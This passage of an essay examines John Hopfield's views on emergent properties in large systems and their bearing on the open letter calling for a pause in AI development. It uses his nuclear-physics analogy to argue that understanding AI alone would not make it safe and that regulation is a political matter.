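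If Hopfield is right that new properties appear when a system becomes large and complex enough, researchers could spend the whole pause studying GPT-4 and still not know what a bigger model would do. A supporter of the letter could answer that this is why nobody should build the bigger model yet. But that would justify a much longer pause, lasting until there is some way to check a new model for hidden properties.

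Understanding AI systems wouldn't be enough to make them safe, as Hopfield's own example of nuclear physics shows. In an interview that October, he explained that he had avoided the branch of physics that would have taken him towards nuclear weapons. Kihiczak, in *A Framework to Understand the World*, quotes him as saying that people now understand the physics of these weapons and that they are "much more of a political issue". The weapons are still dangerous. The letter's requests for regulators, audits and liability address the political side of AI, about which Hopfield said very little.
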